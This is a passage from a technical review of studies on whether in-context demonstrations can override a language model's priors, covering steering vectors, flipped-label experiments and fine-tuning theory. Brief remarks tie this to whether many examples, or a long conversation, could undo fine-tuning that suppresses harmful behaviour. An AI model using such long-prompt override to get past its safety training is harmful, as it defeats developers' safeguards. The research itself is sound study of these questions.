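The curves had the predicted S shape when plotted against *N*^(1 − *α*). Steering towards an attitude moved them left, so the model needed fewer examples, and steering away moved them right. To check the fit, the researchers repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results.

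| Model | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for crossover counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 also reached 0.98 for behaviour. It began to match the attitudes after only a few examples, so the larger model's prior was not harder to override.

These results are good evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add up on the log-odds scale. The fit used the same *γ* and *α* for all steering strengths. If steering had also changed how much the model learned from each example, the curves would have changed shape, not just position, and the predictions for the missing strengths would probably have been worse.

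These results are weaker evidence that examples can override any prior. The researchers deliberately chose attitudes that they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 demonstrations. That choice would tend to exclude any attitude that models adopt only up to a limit, however many examples they see. The formula was also tested on steering strengths left out of the fit, but every fit used results from the full range of 0 to 128 examples, so the test does not show that results from short prompts can predict what will happen in long ones.

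High correlations are also fairly easy to get here. The models often adopted an attitude quickly and then stayed near 100%, so many of the 725 averages were easy to predict. Doubling every predicted crossover count would also leave the correlation with the actual counts unchanged, although the paper's plots do show the predicted boundary close to the measured one.

Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. A single prompt may cross over well before or after the predicted number of examples. Averaging curves that cross at different points also produces a gentler slope than any individual curve has, so the fitted *γ* may understate how sharply the model's answers change as examples are added to a single prompt.

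### Where the formula fits less well

Steering acted like a change of prior only within a limited range of strengths, which differed between attitudes. At high strengths, the models' answers drifted towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, even after very long prompts. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the steering vector was poor or that the model does not represent the concept at all.

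Narcissism took more examples to bring out in Llama than the other four attitudes did, and steering affected it less. The researchers attribute both results to the questions carrying a weaker signal of narcissism, which leaves examples and steering with less effect. In the formula, a weaker signal means a smaller *γ* and a smaller *a*, so the high crossover count here need not mean a strong prior.

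They also tried attitudes that the models readily endorse, such as an interest in science. The correlation was 0.87, and some curves rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the others. The fit is still fairly close, but the formula seems to work best for the low-prior attitudes it was designed to explain.

### Flipped labels on financial news

An appendix to the study applies the method to flipped labels. The task was to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations rotated the labels so that each kind of sentence had the wrong one. The steering vector was the difference between the activations under the ordinary and rotated labels.

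The formula predicted the probability of the rotated label at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.96. The model learned the new labelling, though more slowly than it learned the attitudes. This is the study's most useful result on whether examples can override a prior, because the prompts held up to 128 demonstrations, four times as many as Flan-PaLM received.

The study does not show why flipped labels needed more examples. A lower *b*, a smaller *γ* or a larger *α* would each have this effect. One plausible reason is that an attitude is a single inclination that applies to every question, whereas the rotated labels require the model to give three familiar words new meanings at once.

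Having three labels also means that the formula could predict the crossover too late. The rotated label could overtake the ordinary one at 40% to 35%, with the rest of the probability on the third label. The formula uses the log odds of the demonstrated labelling against everything else combined, which would still be negative at that point because the rotated label has less than half of the probability. This can't happen with two labels, since the leading one always has more than half.

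### Biased coins

Coin flips allow a stricter test of whether models update as Bayes' rule requires, because a researcher can calculate the correct answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave base and instruction-tuned models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and found that every model assigned a higher probability to "heads" than to "tails".

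Stating the coin's rate of heads in the prompt did little to change this. Base models generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, whatever the stated rate, and instruction-tuned models did only somewhat better. But listing the results of actual flips moved the predictions towards the right rate. Three flips made a large difference, although a hundred did not entirely close the gap. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the errors came mostly from poor priors rather than faulty updating, as we would expect if a model can learn well from a bad starting point.

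They also found that models give more weight to recent evidence. In one test, the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Bayes' rule fitted the model's predictions better when each new flip reduced the weight of everything before it, including the prior. In the best fit, each flip multiplied that weight by 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. After three flips, the prior in the tuned model would therefore have about a tenth of its original weight.

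The coin experiment reaches the same outcome differently, because the prior itself fades. In the formula used by Bigelow and colleagues, the prior stays at full strength and slowly accumulating evidence outweighs it. If tuned models generally forget faster, examples might override their priors more easily in this respect, but the evidence is mixed. Gemma-2-2B also forgot faster after instruction tuning, whereas Mistral-7B forgot more slowly. A mild preference for heads is also much easier to overcome than odds of 1 to 8,000 against a flipped label.

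### Whether fine-tuning acts like steering

Bigelow and colleagues changed the prior only by adding a steering vector. They did no fine-tuning themselves, and they tested only models that were already fine-tuned, not the corresponding base models. Their results show that examples can outweigh a prior that steering has lowered. Applying this to a prior lowered by fine-tuning assumes that fine-tuning has the same kind of effect as steering.

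There is some reason to think that fine-tuning can be treated as adding a steering vector. Each layer of a network adds constants, called biases, to its calculations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector is equivalent to adjusting a bias, so steering is a special case of changing the model's parameters. The relevant question here is whether, conversely, fine-tuning in practice amounts to adding a vector.

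Fine-tuning sometimes does something close to moving a starting probability. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several narrow tasks, one of which trained it always to choose the riskier of two options. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For their main analysis, they put the extra weights in a single layer and measured what these added to the activations at 40 places in two texts, one from the training data and the other an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

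The additions almost always lay along the same line, even in the passage about Trafalgar. Wang and colleagues then discarded the fine-tuning and trained a steering vector directly. On the tasks without a hidden trigger, the vector produced the wider changes in behaviour they were studying as well as LoRA did, or better. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the analysis to other kinds of training, including training on insecure code.

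If instruction tuning worked this way, it would shift the log odds by a roughly constant amount and leave the effect of each example unchanged, as the first view requires. But these were narrow tasks with one behaviour each to learn, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether adding demonstrations changed the shape of the learning curve. Instruction tuning on 1,800 tasks, which updates all of a network's weights, could change how a model uses its prompt in far more ways.

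Fine-tuning can also do things that steering cannot. A network block typically calculates a change to its input activations and adds that change to the input. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), fine-tuning the block can alter only the change, while steering after the block alters the whole sum. The two methods can therefore produce different functions, and in the paper's experiments, using both worked better than using either alone. For instance, a fine-tuned block might respond less to demonstrations while treating other text as before. This would appear in the formula as a smaller *γ*, and a steering study that assumes a constant shift could not reveal it.

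### More than two alternatives

The formula also reduces every choice to a target and its opposite. This suits yes-or-no questions, but fine-tuned models usually have more options. A chat model asked for something harmful can comply, refuse, give a partial answer or change the subject, and examples of compliance may lower the probability of some of the other responses sooner than others.

In a follow-up study, *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had a model read stories one sentence at a time and rate how far each of six emotions applied. The ratings moved along smooth paths through a space with only a few dimensions, and steering shifted those paths in predictable directions. So the idea that text and steering both move a model's estimates seems to extend to cases with more than two alternatives.

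The simple curve does not extend as easily. The steady rise of *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*) assumes that the examples all support the same conclusion and are about equally informative. Flipped-label prompts are built that way, but a story can become sad and then happy again, and the amount of evidence in a sentence varies widely with what it describes. A long conversation in which a user gradually draws a model away from its training may not fit the assumption either.

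## The view that some priors set a limit which more examples do not pass

On this view, the flipped answer shown in the examples gains probability for a while, and may overtake the ordinary one, but in some cases its probability then levels off however many examples follow. If the evidence from examples kept growing instead, a long enough prompt would override any finite prior.

The best evidence for such a limit comes from Kossen and colleagues, who concluded that in-context learning could not fully overcome the preferences their models had before seeing any examples.

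### Plateaus in ten open models

The ten models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Six came from Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families and four from the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon family. The nine tasks included classifying sentiment, hate speech and news topics, and four required comparing two sentences or two questions. Each flipped-label curve averages results over 100 random draws of examples.

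Besides accuracy, Kossen and colleagues measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With flipped labels, accuracy generally rose above guessing, so the models were learning from the examples. But their predictions stayed less certain than with natural labels, and the difference remained when the curves levelled off. The models learned the arbitrary labels A and B faster than flipped labels and more slowly than natural ones, as we would expect if the prior helps with natural labels and interferes with flipped ones.

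The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when the labels were flipped, with the longest prompt each could take. It covers the five tasks that don't involve comparing two texts, because the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on the other four even with natural labels.

| Model | Film reviews | Subjectivity | Financial news | Hate speech | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
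| LLaMA-2-7B | 34 | −3 | 15 | 26 | 47 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14 | 1 | 12 | 18 | 37 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 51 |
| Falcon-7B | 49 | 39 | 34 | 20 | 63 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 63 | 46 | 48 | 42 | 71 |
| Falcon-40B | 15 | 17 | 36 | 20 | 58 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 29 | 30 | 45 | 53 | 49 |

The standard errors range from 1 to about 8 points, so small differences mean little. LLaMA-2-70B lost almost no accuracy on film reviews and none on hate speech, but it was less certain on both. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the change on film reviews is about the same as a drop from 98% to 92 or 93% in the probability given to one answer. The news topic task was much harder. It has four labels, which the researchers rotated, and a prompt had room for only 45 examples, or about 11 per topic.

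*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, the 2023 study of PaLM and Flan-PaLM, claims that large models can override their priors, but Kossen and colleagues say their own results contradict this. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as overriding. The PaLM study tested whether a model gives the flipped answer most of the time, whereas Kossen and colleagues also require it to become as confident as it is with natural labels. A developer who relies on fine-tuning to keep a harmful behaviour suppressed needs the limit to be well below the point where the model follows the examples most of the time, so a limit of 92% would give no protection.

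### Evidence that the prior causes the plateau

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models are bad at learning reversed labels even when they have no prior on the task. They used 109 private messages between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen in training, and the model had to say who wrote each one. Swapping the two names made little difference to the accuracy of the LLaMA-2 models, and the differences in certainty were much smaller than on most other tasks. So the models had trouble with reversed labels when the labels contradicted something they had already learned, not because of the reversal itself.

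The researchers also tried putting an instruction before the examples to tell the models about the change, such as one explaining that negative means positive and vice versa. On film reviews, this helped LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B at first, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. With or without the instruction, the curves levelled off below the natural-label curve. If a low starting point were the only problem, both curves should have caught up with the natural-label one. The instructions helped LLaMA-2-70B surprisingly little.

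Correcting for a model's general bias toward certain label words did not help much either. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability it would have regardless of the review, then rescales the results. This can remove a bias toward the word "positive" that applies to every review, but it doesn't change the link between "positive" and praise, which is the prior that matters here.

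### The two fine-tuned models

Only the two Falcon-Instruct models had been fine-tuned. None of the models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. So most of this evidence is about priors from pretraining.

The two Falcon pairs suggest that fine-tuning made flipped labels harder to follow. The instruction-tuned version lost more accuracy than the original in nine of the table's ten comparisons, and the exception, Falcon-40B on news topics, is within the margin of error. The tuned models' better accuracy with natural labels could explain part of this.

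The most striking result is for Falcon-7B-Instruct on film reviews, where its accuracy was 63 points lower with flipped labels than with natural ones. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model gave the flipped answer at most 37% of the time. It had still not reached the crossover after 67 examples, about twice as many as Flan-PaLM saw. By the same calculation, the original Falcon-7B gave the flipped answer at most 51% of the time.

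This could be a limit set by the prior, or Falcon-7B-Instruct may have been poor at learning from examples of any kind. It was also the only one of the ten models that did no better than guessing on the private messages, where it had no prior to overcome.

### Short prompts can make a curve look flat

The LLaMA and Falcon models accepted up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and LLaMA-2 accepted up to 4,096. This left room for 13 to 140 examples, depending on the model and task. Kossen and colleagues judged that further examples were unlikely to close the gap, but they had no room to add more.

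Over a short range of example counts, evidence that grows slowly can appear to have stopped growing. If it grows with the square root of the number of examples, going from 100 to 140 examples adds only 18%, while going from 100 to 1,000 would more than triple it.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy can seem close to a ceiling when the prompt is short, yet go higher with a longer prompt. The paper compares Llama-2-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further to accept prompts of 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. In one task, sorting questions into 50 types, the original model was within 5% of its best accuracy at 75 examples and reached 61% at 131, when its prompt was full. The 32,000-token version reached 76%. The 80,000-token version reached 77% and needed about 500 examples to get within 5% of its best.

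The extra training may explain part of the improvement. On a simpler version of the task with six question types, the 32,000-token model did better with 100 examples than the original did with any number, so the number of examples can't be the whole reason. The labels were also all natural, so the results might differ for a prior that contradicts the examples. Still, Bertsch and colleagues give good reason not to treat a plateau within 4,096 tokens as permanent.

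### Label meanings as anchors

Krishna Kumar argues that this limit exists in newer models because pretraining anchors the meanings of label words too firmly for examples to change them. The study tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. Its "semantic override rate" of zero is not evidence of a limit, because no model could score above zero on that measure. More informatively, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped answer about half the time after eight examples with flipped labels, both on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and on full reviews from the film website IMDB.

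Krishna Kumar interprets these half-and-half answers as a failure to learn either rule. A model on its way from one rule to the other would also give mixed answers, and the full results on SST-2 look more like this. They show the percentage of answers that followed the flipped labels:

| Model | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.5 | 16.6 | 33.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.6 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
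| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.9 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.7 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 16.0 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 13.0 | 12.1 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 9.9 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 37.0 |

Every model followed the flipped labels more often with eight examples than with four, and the base Llama model's rate rose from a third of its answers to nearly two thirds. These rates were still rising when the experiment stopped. Gemma-3-4B-IT changed the least and would be the best candidate for a limit, but finding one would require a much longer prompt.

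The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on SST-2 without examples, 90.5% for the base model and 90.4% for the tuned one. After eight flipped examples, the base model followed the new labels more often than the tuned one, by 10 points on SST-2 and 7 points on IMDB. The IMDB figures are less reliable because the software cut the beginning off any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens. Eight full-length reviews may have exceeded that limit, in which case the cut would have removed the instruction and some of the examples.

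The task of judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing provides better evidence that examples can fail to override a prior. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the true label only 40.6% of the time without examples. One example with a flipped (wrong) label raised this to 67.6%, and four raised it to 74.3%. The examples probably helped the model recognise the task, after which it relied on what it had already learned. Accuracy dipped to 71.6% with eight examples, which may be noise or the start of a turn towards the flipped labels. Either way, a formula in which every example pushes the model the same way doesn't fit the start of this curve.

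### Flipped labels in state-space and hybrid models

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) seems to be evidence against this view, since all seven of its small base models improved on flipped tasks. Three were transformers, the usual design for language models, which gives the model access to every earlier word in the prompt. Two were state-space models, which compress earlier text into an internal state of fixed size, and two were hybrids of both designs. A fixed-size state seems likely to impose a limit, because the examples must share limited space.

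The study used 16 datasets and up to 32 examples. It scored models by macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, so a model can't score well just by favouring a common answer. When the labels are flipped, a high score means the model followed the examples.

| Model | Design | Flipped, 0 examples | Flipped, 16 | Flipped, 32 | Natural, 0 | Natural, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | transformer | 37.7 | 40.8 | 44.8 | 33.8 | 49.3 |
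| Llama-3.2-1B | transformer | 38.5 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | transformer | 35.6 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 28.7 | 37.4 |
| Hymba-1.5B | hybrid | 34.6 | 42.3 | 42.9 | 32.9 | 39.8 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | hybrid | 34.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Mamba-1.4B | state-space | 35.2 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 36.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | state-space | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.3 | 34.1 | 34.9 |

The models gained between 5.5 and 9.2 points from 32 flipped examples, so models of this size can learn a reversed pairing from a prompt. This is little evidence about whether examples can override a prior, because these models hardly had one. Without examples, six of the seven models scored higher on the flipped labels than on the natural ones, and the seventh scored about the same on both. A model with a strong prior would have scored far higher on the natural labels.

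Going from 16 to 32 examples, the state-space and hybrid models gained a point or less, while the transformers gained between 1.2 and 4 points. Models with a fixed-size state may have been levelling off earlier. But the results average only five random draws, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### How a Bayesian learner could reach a ceiling

A ceiling is consistent with the idea that models treat examples as evidence in the way Bayes' rule describes, because a learner that follows the rule can only choose among the hypotheses it has. The following explanations describe what could produce a ceiling, but no experiment has yet established which of them, if any, applies to language models.

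Suppose a learner labels film reviews as positive or negative and can represent only two rules: an ordinary rule, under which labels are correct 95% of the time, and a random rule, under which both labels are equally likely. A flipped label has a 5% chance under the ordinary rule and a 50% chance under the random one, so each flipped example multiplies the odds in favor of the random rule by 10. The learner soon becomes sure that the labels are random and gives each one a probability of 50%. Even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly, more flipped examples would not raise the flipped label's probability above 50%, because the learner cannot represent a rule that reverses the labels.

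A missing rule can't explain most of the plateaus Kossen and colleagues found, because accuracy with flipped labels usually rose above chance. A poorly represented rule fits better. Suppose the learner has a reversed rule that produces the flipped label only 80% of the time. Each flipped example is then 16 times as likely under this rule as under the ordinary one, so even a prior of 1 to 8,000 is outweighed after four examples. The learner becomes certain of the reversed rule but never gives the flipped label a probability above 80%. The flipped label is still its top choice for every review it understands, so accuracy can match the level reached with natural labels while confidence stays lower. LLaMA-2-70B showed this pattern on film reviews.

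In this example, the log odds on the rule keep growing while the log odds on the answer stop growing. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues use doesn't separate the two, so it can't produce this kind of ceiling as long as the total evidence keeps growing.

The influence of earlier examples may also fade. Kossen and colleagues tested this by changing the labels partway through a prompt. Some prompts switched from natural labels to flipped ones, some switched the other way, and some alternated between the two. Even after seeing equal numbers of both, the models favoured the labels they had seen most recently. If they had given every example equal weight, their predictions at that point would have been the same for all three kinds of prompt.

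Fading limits how much evidence can build up. If each example adds *e* to the log odds and every later example multiplies its remaining influence by *λ* (lambda), a number below 1, then the total can never exceed

*e* × (1 + *λ* + *λ*² + …) = *e* / (1 − *λ*)

Gupta and colleagues fitted a *λ* of 0.88 to Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of coin flips. With that value and *e* at 0.5, the limit is about 4.2. The effect on the final answer depends on whether the prior fades too.

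| Prior odds on the demonstrated answer | Ceiling if the prior stays | Ceiling if the prior fades |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 (natural labels) | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 to 20 (flipped labels) | 76% | 98% |
| 1 to 8,000 (flipped labels) | 0.8% | 98% |

If the prior faded along with the examples, performance would end up at the same level with natural and flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues observed a lasting gap, which suggests that, if fading is the cause, the examples fade while the prior stays. This is plausible because the link between praise and "positive" is in the weights and can affect every new prediction, whereas an example gets further away as the prompt grows. An instruction at the start of the prompt would also fade, and the researchers suggest that forgetting may explain why performance sometimes dipped after the instruction's early boost.

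The two explanations differ on what fine-tuning would do. If the plateau comes from an unreliable reversed rule, a stronger prior delays it but doesn't change its height. If it comes from examples whose influence fades while the prior stays fixed, a stronger prior lowers the plateau, and a strong enough one keeps the flipped answer from ever overtaking the original. Under the second explanation, fine-tuning could therefore set a limit that no number of examples would pass, even if it only shifted the starting probability.

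### Examples that match the question

Another experiment by Kossen and colleagues suggests a way past such a limit. They gave models ten labelled film reviews and included the review that the model then had to label. One copy with a flipped label made the flipped answer more likely. With four copies, the models gave the flipped answer every time. So these models can call a good review "negative", but they have difficulty applying the reversed rule to a review that isn't among the examples.

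Very long prompts might therefore help even if the model never fully adopts the rule. A prompt with more reviews is more likely to include one that closely resembles the new review, and the model could copy that one's label. Bertsch and colleagues believe that long prompts work mainly this way. In one test, they let examples influence one another only within blocks, while the final question could draw on all of them. On a task with 77 kinds of banking query, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the normal accuracy, so the model evidently didn't need to combine hundreds of examples into one rule.

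Those experiments used natural labels, so we can only guess that the same would happen with flipped ones. If it did, the curve could level off while the model was learning the rule, then rise again once near matches became common. A plateau at 100 examples would then not reliably predict the result at 2,000.

### Tests with hundreds of examples

No published flipped-label test appears to have given a model from 2025 or 2026 hundreds of examples. This is a serious gap, because a test of that length is the obvious way to tell whether a prior sets a limit or the model is only learning slowly, and prompt length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

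The closest results come from older models. Bigelow and colleagues used financial news with flipped labels and up to 128 examples, a set-up they took from a 2024 study of very long prompts by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues. Models learned the flipped labels in both studies, which is evidence against a limit on that task, at least for the models tested.

The reversed navigation puzzle in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* suggests such a limit. Google's Gemma 2 models did badly on it when given only examples in the prompt, up to 100 of them. But the same models also levelled off when nothing contradicted their priors. Across 23 reasoning tasks with natural answers, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% with 30 examples available and 64.2% with about 150. When it was fine-tuned on prompts containing examples, its average rose from 72.3% to 81.8% over the same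 range. A plateau on the reversed puzzle could therefore come from a general difficulty in using more examples.

The same study shows this difficulty in a task where the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and writes "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, depending on how many ones have appeared so far. With 300 examples in its prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got barely 2% of the strings completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right. The model had no obvious prior favouring another answer, so it seems that it could learn the rule through fine-tuning but hardly at all from a prompt. If a reversed label rule were equally hard to learn from a prompt, the learning curve would stay low, and a researcher looking only at that curve could easily mistake a learning problem for a strong prior.

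## The view that fine-tuning weakens learning from context itself

Fine-tuning could make a model learn less from each demonstration than it did before, as well as changing the answers it expects at the outset. Its learning curve would then rise more slowly or level off lower, even if it started from the same place. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, this would appear as a smaller *γ* or a larger *α*.

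The gap between Llama-2-7B's scores with matched and swapped labels shrank by more than a third after fine-tuning, which is one sign that fine-tuning weakened its ability to learn from context. Much fine-tuning data pairs a request with a good answer and contains no demonstrations, so training on it doesn't reward a model for learning from its prompt. This explains why the ability might not improve. A mathematical analysis by Lee and colleagues shows how such training can also damage it.

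### A model simple enough to solve exactly

Lee and colleagues study a network with a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out a step that makes ordinary attention hard to analyse. This lets them calculate the best possible weights for each kind of training.

The network's task is linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden rule *θ*, a list of *d* numbers. A demonstration pairs an input *x*, also a list of *d* numbers, with the answer

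*y* = *θ* · *x* + noise

where *θ* · *x* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The prompt ends with a new input whose answer the model has to predict. Flipped labels have an exact counterpart here, because replacing *θ* with −*θ* reverses the sign of every answer.

The layer has two sets of weights. The query-key matrix sets how strongly the new input responds to each position in the prompt, and the value matrix sets what it takes from that position. Suppose, to keep the formulas short, that the numbers in each input are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. After pretraining on many random rules with long prompts, the best weights produce

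prediction = [*y*₁(*x*₁ · *x*) + … + *yₙ*(*xₙ* · *x*)] / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of demonstrations. Each demonstrated answer counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. With no demonstrations, the prediction is 0, which is the best guess when every rule is as likely as its reverse. With a great many, it approaches *θ* · *x*, the right answer.

In this model, if the answers contain no noise, the error is higher with 1 to *d* − 2 demonstrations than with none. Results from a very short prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will learn from more demonstrations.

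### Why training without demonstrations can break it

Fine-tuning teaches the model one particular rule, *θ*₀. The zero-shot objective minimises the average squared error on prompts that contain only a new input.

In such a prompt, the new input can only be matched against itself. The pretrained query-key matrix gives this match a strength of *x* · *x*, which grows with the size of the input. Even if the value matrix stored *θ*₀, the match would multiply the answer by *x* · *x*, making it too big for some inputs and too small for others. Training every weight can remove this error by switching off the matching, so all positions count equally. The model then predicts *θ*₀ · *x* exactly.

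The cost appears when demonstrations return to the prompt. From the weights that Lee and colleagues derive, the prediction becomes

[*θ*₀ · *x* + sum over demonstrations of (*θ*₀ · *xᵢ* + *yᵢ* / *w*)] / (*n* + 1)

where *w* is a positive constant that zero-shot training leaves open. Only the first term depends on the new input, and with 99 demonstrations it has a hundredth of its original weight. The other terms average out to 0 in a long prompt. The model therefore drifts towards predicting 0 for everything, whatever rule the demonstrations follow.

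This happens even when the examples follow *θ*₀, the rule the model has just learned. The prior and the examples agree in that case, so the cause is that the model has lost the ability to use the examples, not that its prior is too strong.

If fine-tuning updates only the value matrix, the matching survives. The zero-shot answers are no longer exact, for the reason above, but they come close when *d* is large. With unlimited demonstrations and the value of *w* that works best across tasks, the model predicts

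*θ* · *x* + (*θ*₀ · *x*) / (*d* + 4)

The answer combines the full demonstrated rule with a small, permanent share of the fine-tuned one. This resembles the idea that fine-tuning adds a constant and doesn't change learning from context, except that here the constant is added to the answer rather than to the log odds.

The table shows the average squared error their formulas give for inputs of five numbers, with a noise variance of 0.1 and a *θ*₀ of length 1. The error can't go below 0.10.

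| Training | *θ*₀, no examples | *θ*₀, unlimited | Reversed rule, no examples | Reversed rule, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 4.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tuning the value matrix | 0.32 | 0.11 | 3.43 | 0.11 |

The last two columns are the closest to a flipped-label test. Both fine-tuned models start with large errors and improve as demonstrations are added, but only the one with the intact query-key matrix learns the reversed rule. The other model's error stops falling at 1.10, the error of a model that always answers 0. Its error falls because the examples dilute the old answer, so an improving score on flipped examples doesn't prove that a model is learning from them.

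When Lee and colleagues trained networks of this kind with 20 demonstrations, the errors matched the theory. Networks with two attention heads behaved similarly.

The formulas describe weights that fully minimise the zero-shot error, but developers usually stop fine-tuning well before that point. A full-sized transformer also has many layers and heads, and could store a new rule in some of them while others kept matching examples. The analysis establishes that training without demonstrations can destroy learning from context, but it doesn't establish how much of that ability a language model would lose.

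### The same comparison in a language model

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The training prompts contained no demonstrations. They used LoRA, adding the extra weights either to the query, key and value matrices or to the value matrix alone. They tested each model with no demonstrations and with seven.

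| Accuracy (%) | Humanities, 0 | Humanities, 7 | Science and maths, 0 | Science and maths, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |

Before fine-tuning, adding seven demonstrations to the prompt raised the humanities score by 6.5 points. After fine-tuning on all three matrices, adding them lowered it by 3.2 points. The demonstrations gave ordinary correct answers, which fine-tuning had just made more likely, so a shifted prior should have helped. This drop is the best evidence in the study that fine-tuning changed how the model used its examples. It may also have occurred because the model had just trained on prompts with no demonstrations, which made a prompt with seven unlike its recent training data.

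Updating only the value matrix generally preserved more of the model's ability to learn from context than updating all three matrices. The benefit was clearest in science and maths, where the score fell by 0.4 points instead of 5.0. In the humanities, the score with seven demonstrations fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.1, and the model still did worse with demonstrations than without them. On social science questions, value-only tuning did slightly more damage than tuning all three.

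The whole test had 1,000 questions across four subject areas, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Tuning only the query or key matrix did even less harm on humanities, at 1.6 and 1.1 points. The theory does not predict this, but these models also learned much less from fine-tuning.

Another test used the same questions, but the models had to choose which of four ranges matched each question's word count. The original model got 26.7% right without demonstrations, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With seven demonstrations, the model tuned on all three matrices scored 46.6% and the value-only model 47.8%. Unlike the simple model, whose performance collapsed, both could evidently still learn an unfamiliar task from a prompt. Lee and colleagues give no score for the original model with seven demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of this ability either had lost.

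### Eliciting a skill and steering to a new pattern

With exam questions, demonstrations mostly help the model recognise a task it can already do, which Sorensen and colleagues call capability elicitation.

Predicting how a particular person will answer a survey is different because a model can learn what that person thinks only from their earlier responses, even if it knows a great deal about the topic and about people in general. It has to start with many possibilities open and use the examples to narrow them down. Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability. Flipped labels are an extreme case because the examples have to override a confident prior as well as supply missing information.

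Their test collection, Spectrum Suite, uses data from more than 40 sources, including survey opinions, individual preferences between chatbot answers, and draws from random distributions. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on these tasks, then repeated the experiment with eight datasets that test general capability. The table shows how many comparisons found the tuned version significantly less accurate, about as accurate, or significantly more accurate.

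| Type of task | Less accurate | No significant change | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to a new pattern | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capability | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Each row is one comparison short of the paper's totals of 76 and 24, but the contrast is large enough that this doesn't matter. Two of the seven gains were on predicting people's chatbot preferences, which is close to what developers train chat models for.

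When the examples in a test agree with the prior, the test mainly measures how well the prompt elicits what the model already learned. A tuned model can therefore do very well on ordinary few-shot benchmarks and still be bad at adapting to an unusual pattern. This helps explain why there are reports of instruction tuning both improving and impairing in-context learning.

The tuned models did much worse on probabilities than on accuracy. In a survey task with up to 21 examples per person, Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly after tuning, from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong. Llama's loss on the same task rose only from 1.57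 to 1.76.

Across the multiple-choice and numerical tasks, the tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen had a higher loss in all 50 comparisons. For Llama, the loss was higher in 11 comparisons, unchanged in 11 and lower in 3.

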